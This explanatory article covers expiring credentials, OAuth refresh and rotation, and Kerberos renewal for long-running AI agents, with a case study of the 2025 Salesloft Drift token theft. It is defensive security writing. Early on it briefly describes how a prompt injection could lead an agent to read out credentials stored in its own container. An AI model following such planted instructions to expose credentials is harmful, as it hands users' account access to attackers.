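# Short-lived credentials and expiring capability tokens for AI agents

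## What an expiring credential does, and what renews it

A credential is data that a program presents to show who it is or what it may do. Passwords, API keys and signed tokens are all credentials. A short-lived credential has an expiry time, usually minutes or hours after its creation, after which services reject it. A capability token is a credential that itself gives whoever presents it correctly permission to do a particular thing, such as read one mailbox. Computer networks have used expiring credentials since the 1980s, mainly to limit how long a stolen one can be used. They matter for AI agents because an agent may work for hours in somebody's accounts with nobody watching, and has to keep obtaining new credentials as the old ones expire.

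### An agent and its credentials

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, does that. The harness passes the user's request to the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply specifies, and feeds the result back for the next round. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this loop as the core logic of its coding agent, Codex. The tools are functions such as searching mail or saving a file, and many of them send requests to outside services.

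The service an agent calls receives requests from all over the internet and has no reason to trust the agent's request, so the harness attaches a credential. Where the credential is stored affects how easily an attacker can steal it. In the first design that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read (a prompt injection) could obtain the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment.

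Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper at a small company, asks an agent at 9 a.m. to reconcile the month's invoices, which takes about six hours. The agent has to read her mailbox, write results to the company's cloud storage, and hand part of the work to a second agent. Ana is the principal, the person whose authority the agent acts on. At 10 a.m., with about five hours of work left, she becomes unreachable and can neither approve anything nor stop the agent.

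An agent that can only read Ana's mail can still read the login codes that other services send her. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the keys and tokens an agent needs for its tools from the credentials it comes across while working, such as one-time passwords that arrive by email.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Proving an agent's identity does not prove that it has permission to act. The mail server can verify that a request comes from Ana's agent, but that check does not establish whether Ana wanted this message deleted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) bases its review on this distinction and adds that a model's choice to call a tool establishes neither identity nor permission. In the review's account, the model proposes an action and something else has to decide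 whether to allow it.

Ana's instruction creates a grant, which gives the agent part of her authority under conditions. An issuer, a service that creates credentials, then issues tokens within that grant. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use "approval" only for an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Ana can give approvals until ten o'clock, after which the agent has only the grant.

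Her grant should end when the invoices are done, but that moment isn't tied to a set time. Surapani and colleagues observe that ordinary permission labels such as "files.read" contain no information about a task's purpose or completion. So whoever sets an expiry time has to guess, before the work starts, how long the permission should last.

The idea of putting the permission into the credential is old. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such systems, traces the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT in 1966. In their design for a shared computer, every computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program referred to a capability by its position in the list, and the operating system maintained the list. A token sent across a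 network lacks that protection because it is a string of characters that anyone who sees it can copy.

### Keys that last and tokens that lapse

The simplest credential for a tool is a static API key, a long secret string that works until somebody cancels it. It is normally also a bearer token, meaning it works for anyone who holds it. Static keys remain common in agent tooling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Of these, 2,312 (29%) relied on a static token or key, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access to an account. The other 3,233 required no credential. Most of the open servers in the study's sample looked like tests or demonstrations,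 but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

The risk of keys that never expire is fairly well documented. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services in public view. The keys had been there for 12 months on average. Within two weeks of the researchers notifying the owners, the number of keys still on display fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only from 1,175 to 865, and on day 172 it was 660. The two counts start at different levels, probably because three services blocked the researchers' checks. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without disabling it, which does little good when archives keep copies of old pages. A one-hour token left in the same file would have expired long before most readers found it.

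A key-bound token offers another defence against copying, because it works only for a party that also proves it holds a particular key. The ticket in Kerberos, the login system MIT built for its campus computing programme, Project Athena, is an early form of this idea. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988) explain in *Kerberos* that a program presents the ticket together with an "authenticator", a fresh timestamp encrypted under a session key that never crosses the network in readable form. An eavesdropper who copies the ticket cannot make a new authenticator, but an attacker who breaks into the workstation can take both the ticket and the session key. The proof also doesn't help when the agent itself misuses the token, since a harness acting on a prompt injection holds the right key and will pass every check.

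Revocation, which means cancelling a credential or grant before it expires, requires somebody to notice a problem and a message to reach every service that would otherwise accept the token, while expiry requires only a clock. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can survive the revocation of a single token: credentials derived from it, cached permissions, and operations that a service has already accepted and will not check again. If Ana's colleague revokes the agent's storage token at eleven, an upload already in the queue may still go through, and the second agent's own token still works. Expiry doesn't stop the upload either, but the second agent's token will eventually expire even if nobody knows that agent exists. Zhu and Wang therefore treat short-lived credentials as a limit on how long authority lasts after its controller has disappeared.

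A token's expiry depends only on time, so it can cut off a legitimate job halfway through. It can also leave a token valid after the reason for it has gone, a failure that *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls stale authorization. The survey found almost no work on retiring a token as soon as its authority lapses.

### How long a thief has

A thief who copies a token with lifetime L at a random moment before it expires can use it for L/2 on average and L at most. The average is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token. A thief who can choose the moment will wait for a fresh token and get nearly all of L, so it is safer to plan for L.

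A stolen token is less likely to work the longer the thief takes to find it. Suppose a token lasts L minutes, the harness writes it to a log file at a random point in its life, and the thief finds the log d minutes later. The chance that the token still works is 1 − d/L. For a 60-minute token, that is two in three after 20 minutes and zero after an hour. Expiry therefore helps most against slow leaks, like the keys that Demir and colleagues found on web pages. It helps much less against malware that sends tokens off within seconds, because half an hour may be enough for a program to copy a mailbox.

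Shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewal, a drawback that Steiner and colleagues called the ticket lifetime problem. Their tickets lasted eight hours, and a user who stayed logged in for longer had to type the password again. Ana's six-hour job needs five renewals for each service with 60-minute tokens and 23 with 15-minute tokens.

All of these figures assume that the thief took the token and nothing else.

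### What stands behind the token

Renewing a token requires something that outlasts it. In OAuth this is a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, the credentials it sends with each request. For programs running in a data centre it may be a workload identity, which a platform gives to a running program after attestation, a check of evidence about the program and its machine. Surapani and colleagues describe a bootstrap paradox, in which an agent needs a credential to get its first credential. To keep that first credential from becoming a master key, they have it prove only which program is running, and issue the authority to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the request.

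Kerberos is a simple example. When a user logs in, the issuer sends back a ticket-granting ticket, encrypted so that only the user's password can decrypt it. The workstation decrypts the ticket and then erases the password. For the next eight hours, it uses the ticket to get further tickets for particular servers, none of which can outlast the ticket-granting ticket. (Deriving a token that permits the same as its parent or less is called attenuation.) When the ticket-granting ticket expires, the user has to type the password again to get a new one.

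A program that runs overnight has no one present to renew its credentials. Kohl (1989) addressed this problem in *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, posted to the Kerberos mailing list in July of that year. A long computation needs a long-lived ticket, but a thief can use such a ticket for longer. With short-lived tickets, the program would have to keep the user's secret key to request new ones. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), the later standard, rates keeping the key as an even greater risk.

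Kohl's solution was to give the ticket two time limits, one for the current copy and a later one after which it can't be renewed. Neuman's reply (1989), also titled *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, set out the revised rule. A renewed ticket expires at the earliest of three times: the renewal time plus the old ticket's lifetime, the renewal time plus the requested lifetime, and the fixed renewal limit. For example, suppose an eight-hour ticket is issued at 9 a.m. with a renewal limit 24 hours later. Renewing it at 4 p.m. extends it to midnight, and renewing again at 11 p.m. extends it to 7 a.m. A last renewal at 6 a.m. would extend it to 2 p.m., but the limit ends it at 9 a.m., after which a new login is required.

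The program has to request renewal before its current ticket expires, and the issuer can refuse. Kohl wanted the issuer to keep a "hot list" of stolen tickets and check it at each renewal. Each entry refers to the time of the original login, which stays the same when a ticket is renewed, so one entry blocks a stolen ticket and all tickets renewed from it. In a reply to the proposal, Saltzer (1989) thought this was more than a first version needed. The issuer could instead note the user's name and refuse all of that user's renewals until the outstanding tickets had expired.

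A program that holds a renewable ticket and its session key has the refresh right, the ability to obtain a new credential when the old one expires, but the issuer decides whether it should get one. In Saltzer's version, the program's access ends even though it still has everything it had before. The issuer's decision is only as good as the check behind it, and the 2005 standard permits the hot-list check but doesn't require it. If an issuer checks only that the ticket is genuine and in date, then in practice whoever holds the refresh right decides whether the credential is renewed.

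A thief who steals the means of renewal along with the token can keep renewing until the grant expires or someone revokes it. If the issuer checks for revocation only at renewal, the last token stays valid for up to one token lifetime after revocation. Suppose a theft happens at 10:00 and someone reports it at noon, when the issuer immediately revokes the grant. The thief loses access by 1:00 at the latest with 60-minute tokens, and by 12:15 with 15-minute tokens. In both cases, the thief has access for the two hours before the report. If nobody reports the theft, the token lifetime makes no difference, and the thief keeps access until the grant expires, or indefinitely if it has no end date.

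### Ten o'clock

If Ana's agent starts with 60-minute tokens, the first ones expire just as she becomes unreachable, so all five renewals for each service happen while she is away. With 15-minute tokens, each service needs 23 renewals, of which three happen while she can still answer a question and 20 happen afterwards.

If every renewal needs Ana's consent, the work stops at ten with most of the invoices unreconciled. But an agent that needs only the refresh right to renew keeps its access all day, even after a prompt injection in a supplier's email. Ana's silence gives little guidance, since she has neither withdrawn her permission nor confirmed it. She could have set terms at nine o'clock, for example that no token may run past three in the afternoon, or that the issuer must refuse renewal once a colleague reports a problem. For each credential, somebody has to decide what it permits,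 when it expires, who can obtain the next one, and what the issuer checks before issuing it.

Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan. For example, the first agent might give the second a copy of its refresh right at half past nine. If the first agent is shut down at noon but the grant isn't revoked, the second can keep reading invoices, and renewing its access to them, until the grant ends.

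## OAuth: an access token that expires and a refresh token that replaces it

OAuth is the system behind the browser pages where users decide whether an application may read their mail. It lets them grant access without giving the application their password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, released OAuth 2.0 in 2012. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is its intended replacement and was still a draft in October 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agent tools use, already builds on an earlier version of that draft.

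### Ana's consent

Suppose Ana's mailbox is behind an MCP server and, at nine o'clock, the harness has no credential for it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 revision) describes what happens next.

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and returns the address of a file that lists the issuers it trusts, usually along with the permissions the harness will need.
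2. The harness generates a random secret and opens Ana's browser at the issuer's consent page. The link contains a hash of the secret (a scrambled form that nobody can turn back into the original), the server the harness wants to reach, and the permissions it wants.
3. Ana logs in to the issuer and agrees.
4. The issuer sends her browser back to the harness with a short string, the authorization code.
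5. The harness sends the code and the original secret straight to the issuer, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 2.
6. The issuer returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token.

OAuth sends a code through the browser instead of the access token because web addresses end up in browser histories and log files. A thief who copies the code can't exchange it for a token without the client secret, which never passes through the browser.

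The permissions on the consent page are called scopes, which are short labels such as "mail.read", and Ana's consent covers only the ones listed. If the agent finds at eleven that it has to reply to a supplier, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope. The harness then has to take Ana back to the consent page, but she is unreachable by then, so the reply waits. Refreshing doesn't help, because a new access token can't contain a scope she never agreed to. The MCP rules recommend that a harness asking for a new scope also request its earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose them. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate over a long connection.

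### The first refresh

Ana's access token lasts 60 minutes. The harness can replace it early or wait until the mail server rejects it. tianpan.co's *Your OAuth Tokens Expire Mid-Task*, a blog post on long-running agents, recommends refreshing after 70 to 80% of the token's lifetime and, if a service rejects a token anyway, refreshing once and retrying once. At 80%, Ana's harness refreshes every 48 minutes, starting at 9:48, while she is still at her desk. The six-hour job needs seven refreshes, compared with five if the harness waited for each token to expire.

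Ana doesn't see the refresh happen. The issuer checks that the refresh token is genuine, hasn't expired or been revoked, and belongs to the application presenting it. The last check depends on how well the application can prove its identity. A program on a company's own server can do this with a secret stored there, and OAuth calls it a confidential client. When thousands of people install a program on their laptops, anyone can take a copy apart and find a secret stored in it. OAuth calls such programs public clients, and they include many coding agents.

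None of these checks involves the invoices, so if the agent finishes at three and something requests a new token at four, the issuer will supply it.

An issuer could also check at each refresh whether the user still has the authority that the agent is using, as the tianpan.co post proposes. The post gives the example of a user who starts an agent at 9:00 and loses their job at 9:30, while the agent carries on in their name because its refresh token still works. With the check, the refresh would fail, the task would pause, and a person would decide what to do. The check would not catch a prompt injection, because Ana is still employed and still entitled to read her mail.

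Some issuers provide a refresh token only if the application asks for one. This convention comes from OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, in which the application requests a scope called "offline_access". "Offline" means that the user may be away when the application uses the access. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, notes that plain OAuth has no standard way to make this request. The issuer instead decides based on what the application has declared it can handle and on its own policy.

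### Cancelling one token and not the other

At eleven, Ana's colleague sees something odd in the mailbox and revokes the agent's grant on the issuer's settings page. How quickly the agent loses access depends on how the mail server checks access tokens.

Many access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the user, the scopes and the expiry time into the token and signs it, often in a format called JSON Web Token. The mail server verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, checks the expiry time, and accepts or rejects the request without contacting the issuer. This is fast, and it keeps working when the issuer is down. But the mail server can't detect the revocation. The harness last refreshed the token at 10:36, so the agent can keep reading mail until 11:36.

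Unlike the access token, the refresh token is presented only to the issuer, which has a record of the revocation, so the harness's attempt to use it at 11:24 fails. The OAuth revocation standard, summarised in Muonics' *Oauth Workgroup RFCs*, also allows the issuer to cancel other tokens from the same grant when it cancels one. Cancelling a self-contained access token has no effect until a service checks the token with the issuer.

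Token introspection, an OAuth extension from 2015, lets a service check with the issuer whether an access token is active. The issuer's reply can also include the token's scopes and expiry time. If the mail server checks on every request, the agent loses the mailbox as soon as the colleague revokes access. However, each check adds a network round trip, and the mail server stops working whenever the issuer does. If the agent makes 3,000 mail requests in six hours, the issuer has to answer 3,000 queries on top of its seven refreshes. A mail server that remembers each answer for five minutes needs at most 72 queries, but then a revoked token can work for up to five minutes more. A self-contained token with a five-minute lifetime would give about the same delay, but the harness would do the extra work, because it would have to refresh the token more often.

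### Rotation, and how it catches a thief

RFC 9700, the IETF's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, sets out defences against stolen refresh tokens. For public clients, issuers must either tie the refresh token to a private key that the application holds or rotate the token.

With rotation, a refresh token works only once. Each refresh returns a new access token and a new refresh token, and the issuer cancels the old refresh token but keeps a record of which grant it belonged to. If somebody later presents the old token, two parties must have had it.

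Suppose the harness starts with refresh token R0, and a thief copies it at 9:20. The thief uses it first, at 9:30, and gets R1 and an access token good until 10:30. When the harness presents R0 at 9:48, the issuer detects that the token has already been used but can't determine whether the thief or the harness sent it, so it revokes R1, the currently valid refresh token. The thief can't refresh again, but if the access token is self-contained, it will still open the mailbox until 10:30. Ana is at her desk and can consent again to restore the harness's access.

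If the harness refreshes first, at 9:48, and the thief tries R0 at 10:15, the thief gets nothing. The issuer still revokes R1 because it can't tell the two cases apart. The harness discovers this at 10:36, after Ana has gone. RFC 9700 acknowledges that revoking the token stops the attack but forces the legitimate application to get a new grant from the user. This is a brief annoyance when the user is present, but Ana's agent loses the rest of the day's work.

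Rotation also fails to detect some thefts near the end of a job. Suppose the harness refreshes for the last time at 14:36 and finishes at 15:00. A thief who copies the newest refresh token after 14:36 and waits for the agent to stop can keep refreshing without a collision, because nobody else will present a token from that grant. The harness could prevent this by revoking its refresh token when the job ends, which the revocation standard allows. RFC 9700 also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but a thief can avoid this by continuing to refresh.

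### When the second party is another copy of the agent

In the earlier example, Ana's first agent gave the second a copy of its refresh token, R0, at 9:30. With rotation, R0 stops being valid once the first agent refreshes at 9:48. When the second agent presents R0 at 10:15, the issuer can't distinguish it from a thief, and both agents lose access within the hour.

This happens in practice, usually between processes of one program that share a stored login. OpenAI's Codex had the fault until March 2026. Users had reported repeated token-refresh errors, mostly when several Codex processes were running, and the errors stopped when they closed the extra ones. Chen's *Fix*, which corrected the fault, describes the sequence. Process A exchanged R0 for R1 and saved R1 to disk. Process B still had R0 and the time of the earlier refresh in memory. That old time made the login appear stale at B's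 next check, so B sent R0 to the issuer. The refresh failed, B logged the error and kept the invalid token, and the next check repeated the failure.

Chen reproduced the fault with two processes, A and B, one login file and a mock issuer. Before the change, the issuer received two refresh requests with the same token, and B ended up with the old one. After the change, the issuer received only one request, because B read the file first, found that A had already refreshed, and used A's token.

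Reading the file first works only if the file contains the right token. *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, an earlier Codex change, describes a user who starts two copies of the program and then logs in to a different account, which overwrites the file. The first copy refreshes its old login but doesn't save the result, because the file now belongs to the other account. The second copy then has a used token in memory and no replacement on disk.

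Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a similar problem. Its release notes from May 2026 list a fix for "a refresh-token race" that wiped the credentials shared by parallel sessions, so that all of them lost access. A release soon afterwards addressed refresh tokens that were lost when connections to several MCP servers refreshed at once. Anthropic wrote that people with several such servers "should no longer need daily re-authentication". *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a user's post from the same month, reports repeated logins in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user kept about four windows open, and at least one of them required a new login within 24 hours.

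These reports don't always show whether the issuer revoked the grant because it suspected theft or the program lost the new token. Either way, the user has to log in again. The reports also don't show how common the failure is among agents in general, because people mostly post about logins that break.

The usual fix is a lock. One process takes the lock, refreshes, saves the new tokens and releases the lock while the others wait. According to the tianpan.co post, a process that has waited must reread the stored token before doing anything else. Otherwise the processes still send the same colliding requests, just one after another. In a log from another Cursor forum thread, *Cursor does not refresh OAuth access tokens for MCP Servers*, the whole cycle took 165 milliseconds.

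A lock on one laptop can't coordinate two agents on different machines. OpenAI's guide to running Codex on automated build servers, *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, requires a separate login file for each machine or sequence of jobs, and forbids using the same file in two jobs at once. If another machine rotates the token first, somebody has to log in by hand and install a fresh file. The difficulty of sharing a rotating credential pushes automated jobs back towards API keys, which don't expire by themselves and which OpenAI recommends for most of this work.

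Issuers can also let an application reuse a refresh token that has been replaced. Shopify's *More resilient refreshes for expiring offline access tokens* announces that an application may now retry its previous refresh token until it starts using the replacement. The limit used to be 60 minutes. The change lets an application recover if it loses the reply to a refresh, and should also help a second process that arrives slightly late with the old token. It also weakens theft detection, because a thief who presents the old token in that interval looks like an application retrying. For Ana's agent, the interval would run from one refresh to the next, or 48 minutes.

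### How long a token may lie idle, and how long the grant lasts

Rotation determines how often a refresh token changes, but not how long the replacements can continue. The 2012 standard sets no rules for this and describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting". Many issuers have since set their own limits, which an application often detects when a refresh fails.

*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), an IETF OAuth working group draft dated 8 May, proposes that issuers report two limits with each refresh token. The first, "refresh_token_timeout", is how long the application may hold the token without using it, and the second, "authorization_expires_in", is how long the user's grant has left. Using the refresh token restarts the first limit but does not extend the second. In the draft's definition, refresh tokens "do not grant authorization or renew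 authorization". Kohl's renewable Kerberos tickets had the same kind of fixed outer limit in 1989.

In the draft's example, the issuer requires a refresh at least every 7 days and the user has granted access for 10 days. A refresh token may not last longer than its grant, so on day *t* the timeout is 7 days or the remaining 10 − *t* days, whichever is shorter.

| Day | refresh_token_timeout | authorization_expires_in |
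|---|---|---|
| 0 (consent) | 604,800 seconds (7 days) | 864,000 seconds (10 days) |
| 2 (refresh) | 604,800 seconds (7 days) | 691,200 seconds (8 days) |
| 7 (refresh) | 259,200 seconds (3 days) | 259,200 seconds (3 days) |

A refresh on day 2 gives the application a full 7-day timeout again, with 8 days left on the grant. On day 7 only 3 days of the grant remain, so the timeout drops to 3 days as well. A refresh on day 9 would return one day for both. After day 10 none of the application's tokens will work, and the user has to consent again.

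Now suppose the application does nothing after day 0 and first tries to refresh on day 8. The grant has two days left, but the refresh token expired on day 7. The issuer returns the error "invalid_grant", and the application has to send the user back through the consent page. OAuth uses the same code for a revoked token, so if a harness fails overnight, the error may not show whether the token expired from disuse or was revoked for suspected theft.

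The idle limit makes forgotten tokens useless to a thief who, for example, opens an old backup a month later. It does little about a program that is still running. OpenAI's Codex guide includes a sample weekly job that asks the model to reply with the single word "OK", for companies whose real jobs don't run often enough to keep the login fresh. That is a sensible way to keep a build server working, but any program, including a thief's, can avoid an idle timeout just as easily until the grant reaches its own end date.

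The same guide shows why an application would want to know the limit in advance. Codex refreshes its access token before a run if the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, or when a service rejects the token. Under the seven-day limit in Watson's example, a program that relied only on the eight-day rule would always refresh about a day too late.

With both figures, an application can warn the user before the grant runs out. In November 2026, Anthropic added similar features to Claude Code, which now shows a stored login's end date in its status report and, in non-interactive mode, starts warning the user ten days before that date. An application can ask for more time, but only the user or the issuer can extend the grant. Watson also suggests a settings page where users can do this themselves, after which the application finds the new date at its next refresh.

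If Ana makes a six-hour grant at 9:00, the issuer reports 21,600 seconds remaining. It reports 18,720 at 9:48 and 1,440 at the last refresh, at 14:36. The access token from that refresh can last at most 24 minutes, because the draft also forbids access tokens from outliving the grant. A thief who takes the refresh token at 14:40 can use it only until 15:00, which closes most of the gap that rotation leaves at the end of the job. But if the invoices take until 15:20, the agent has to stop at 15:00 with the work unfinished.

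A grant can also have different end dates for different scopes, such as a month for the calendar and no limit for the user's name. The draft recommends that the issuer report the earliest date. This is safe but annoying, because the application may ask for consent sooner than it needs to. An application can avoid that by keeping a separate refresh token for each kind of access, but this means more consent pages and more tokens to manage.

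The draft doesn't require a grant to expire. If a grant has no time limit, the issuer may either leave that value out or return a very large number, such as Watson's example of ten years.

### Who may ask for a refresh token

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol leaves authorization optional, which is consistent with the many open servers that Zhou and colleagues found. A server that the harness runs locally and talks to over standard input and output should skip OAuth and take its credentials from the environment. The protocol requires a server that is reached over the web and uses authorization to check that an access token was meant for it, and forbids the server to pass the token on to another service.

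An application that wants refresh tokens must keep them confidential and should declare that it can use them. It may add "offline_access" to its request if the issuer lists that scope, but it must not assume that it will get a refresh token, since the issuer decides. The tool server has no part in this, and the rules advise it not to list "offline_access" among the scopes it needs. To read a mailbox, the harness needs to send the mail server a valid access token, regardless of how it got that token.

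Dawson had proposed these rules in February, because widely used applications, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't requesting refresh tokens. Their developers couldn't tell whether a given issuer supported or required the "offline_access" scope. Without a request, some issuers gave out no refresh token, and users had to log in repeatedly. A post for Arcade.dev, a company that sells infrastructure for agent tools, recounts this from the point of view of the contributor who wrote the guidance. Arcade's own service issued no refresh tokens to applications that never asked for them. A connection without a refresh token works in a demonstration, when the access token is new, but fails the next morning.

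Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth has supported background access for years. Agents make the need for it more common because they keep working long after the user has left.

The objection to the guidance is that it makes lasting access easier to get, and Dawson raises part of this objection in the proposal. Applications describe themselves to the issuer, so a malicious one can declare that it handles refresh tokens and receive credentials that last for months. Dawson answers that issuers can apply their own tests, such as a list of approved domains or a reputation check. The proposal refers readers to a "risk-based assessment step" in its specification, but the specification has rules only for applications and tool servers, not issuers. Dawson considered guidance for issuers but rejected it, reasoning that the OAuth and OpenID Connect standards already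 cover the subject and that practice varies.

A malicious application gains little from the new text, since it could always have added "offline_access" to its request. The guidance matters more for honest applications. If it works as intended, many that used to lose access overnight will keep a refresh token on the user's laptop, where malware can find it. That risk may well be worth taking so that agents can finish long jobs, but it makes the issuer's decision about whether to grant a refresh token more important. RFC 9700 requires issuers to base that decision on a risk assessment but doesn't specify what the assessment should contain.

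## The Salesloft Drift theft of 2025 and later misuse of lasting credentials

Ana's harness holds one refresh token for her mailbox. A company that runs an agent for hundreds of customers may hold a refresh token for each of them, because the agent has to reach their accounts when nobody is logged in. Salesloft, a sales software company, was in this position with Drift, an AI chat agent that collects sales leads. Its customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and some also connected it to their email. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens for the customer's account, and in 2025 thieves stole them.

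### Ten days in August

The fullest public account of the thefts comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which calls the thieves UNC6395. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used Drift's tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen told CyberScoop that GTIG knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce said the thefts affected a "small number of customers". Both statements may be true, since 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers and GTIG was counting possible victims as well as confirmed ones.

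The thieves exported records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. GTIG assessed that they mainly wanted more credentials. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon Web Services (AWS) access keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are likely to contain such credentials because people paste keys and passwords into them when they ask for help.

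Larsen and colleagues advised victims to search their own records for "AKIA", the prefix of long-term AWS keys, which work until somebody disables them. A thief with one hour's access to a Salesforce account could therefore take a key to another system that would keep working after that access ended. When CyberScoop published its story on 26 August, Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, had not seen any further use of the stolen credentials in its current investigations. However, the exports had ended only about a week before, so it was too early to rule out later misuse.

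The thieves also had tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration. On 9 August they used them to read mail in what GTIG calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. GTIG confirmed this only on 28 August. Until then, Salesloft had told customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that the campaign hadn't affected them.

### Two issuers, two revocations

Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, it and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google said the attacks stopped then, 12 days after the first known export.

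Salesforce could revoke only the tokens it had issued. Google had issued the Drift Email tokens and revoked them after its finding of 28 August, 19 days after the thieves had used them. Google also disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. The Stack (2025) reported that Salesforce disabled Drift's connections to Slack and to Salesforce's marketing product, Pardot. GTIG now advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A customer with five integrations might therefore have to revoke access at five different services.

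The intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June 2025, according to a later company statement quoted by SecurityWeek (2025). They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens from there. Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September. At the time of Salesloft's statement, CyberScoop noted that the company hadn't explained why the tokens were in the cloud environment at all. Some storage is hard to avoid if an agent has to work while its customers are away, but a vendor can choose how well to separate the stored tokens from everything else.

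### Why short access tokens gave little protection

GTIG's report refers to stolen "OAuth tokens" without distinguishing access tokens from refresh tokens. If the thieves had only 60-minute access tokens, they would have had access for at most an hour, though they had automated their exports and could have taken a lot of data in that time.

The thieves could use refresh tokens to get a new access token whenever they wanted one, so shortening the life of access tokens would have done little except make the thieves' software send more requests. Continuous access to one account from the start of 8 August to the end of 18 August would take 264 one-hour tokens or 1,056 fifteen-minute tokens. The thieves may not even have needed refresh tokens to keep their access. Tyler McLellan of GTIG told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft let them reach the tokens of any organisation linked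 to Drift, so they may have been able to take new access tokens from where Drift's tokens were stored.

Drift ran on its vendor's servers, so it could act as a confidential client and present its own secret each time it refreshed a token. This helps if the thief can't reach the secret, but an intruder inside the vendor's cloud environment may well find both the secret and the refresh tokens.

Rotating refresh tokens might have exposed the theft sooner. Drift and the thieves would have tried to use the same tokens, causing hundreds of customer connections to fail, which Salesloft would have found hard to ignore. However, the IETF's rule on rotation doesn't cover confidential clients, and rotation doesn't catch a thief who reads the newest access token from the store and never uses a refresh token.

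An end date on each customer's grant would have given little protection over ten days. If each grant had lasted 30 days and the thieves had copied the refresh tokens at a random point in that period, two thirds of the grants would still have been valid ten days later. Customers who renewed in the meantime would also have put new refresh tokens into the same store.

### What would have limited the damage

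Checking where requests came from looks more promising. Larsen and colleagues list 20 network addresses connected with the campaign. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two belonged to commercial cloud providers. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have rejected the Tor requests even though the tokens were valid. The thieves might then have tried to send requests from inside Drift's cloud environment, but they would have needed to keep their access to it, and Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

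Okta, which sells login services, makes a similar point in *LiteLLM supply chain attack*, a post about a theft of developers' keys through a widely used AI software library. Okta writes that the harm depends largely on whether the owner revokes or replaces a stolen token before the thief uses it, and whether the token works from the thief's program and network address. It recommends its own product for key-bound tokens. For a vendor like Drift, key-binding helps only if the private key is kept apart from the tokens, for example in hardware that never releases it.

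GTIG's advice was mostly about cleaning up after the theft. It told customers to replace any key or password they found in their Salesforce records, reset the passwords of associated users, and set session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session could last. The first step would have been worth taking before the theft, since a thief can't use a support ticket to enter a second system if the ticket contains no password.

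Other attackers have since used the same route. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes intruders who reached customer records through trusted integrations, including Salesloft and Gainsight, and often kept their access. Microsoft saw related activity in many organisations across industries such as retail, education and manufacturing. In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel had a breach that came through the OAuth access of an AI tool from Context.ai. Trend Micro (2026) first dated the intrusion's start to June 2024 but later corrected this to February 2026. The intruders therefore went unnoticed for about two months rather than 22, which is still more than 1,400 times the lifetime of a one-hour token.

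### Secrets that belong to the application

The Drift tokens each depended on a customer's grant. An application can also get access tokens in its own name, with no user involved, by presenting an application secret to the issuer. This is the OAuth client credentials grant. It normally uses no refresh token, because the application can present the secret again whenever a token expires. Anyone who holds the secret can do the same, so a secret that stays valid for a year is enough to get 8,760 one-hour tokens in a row.

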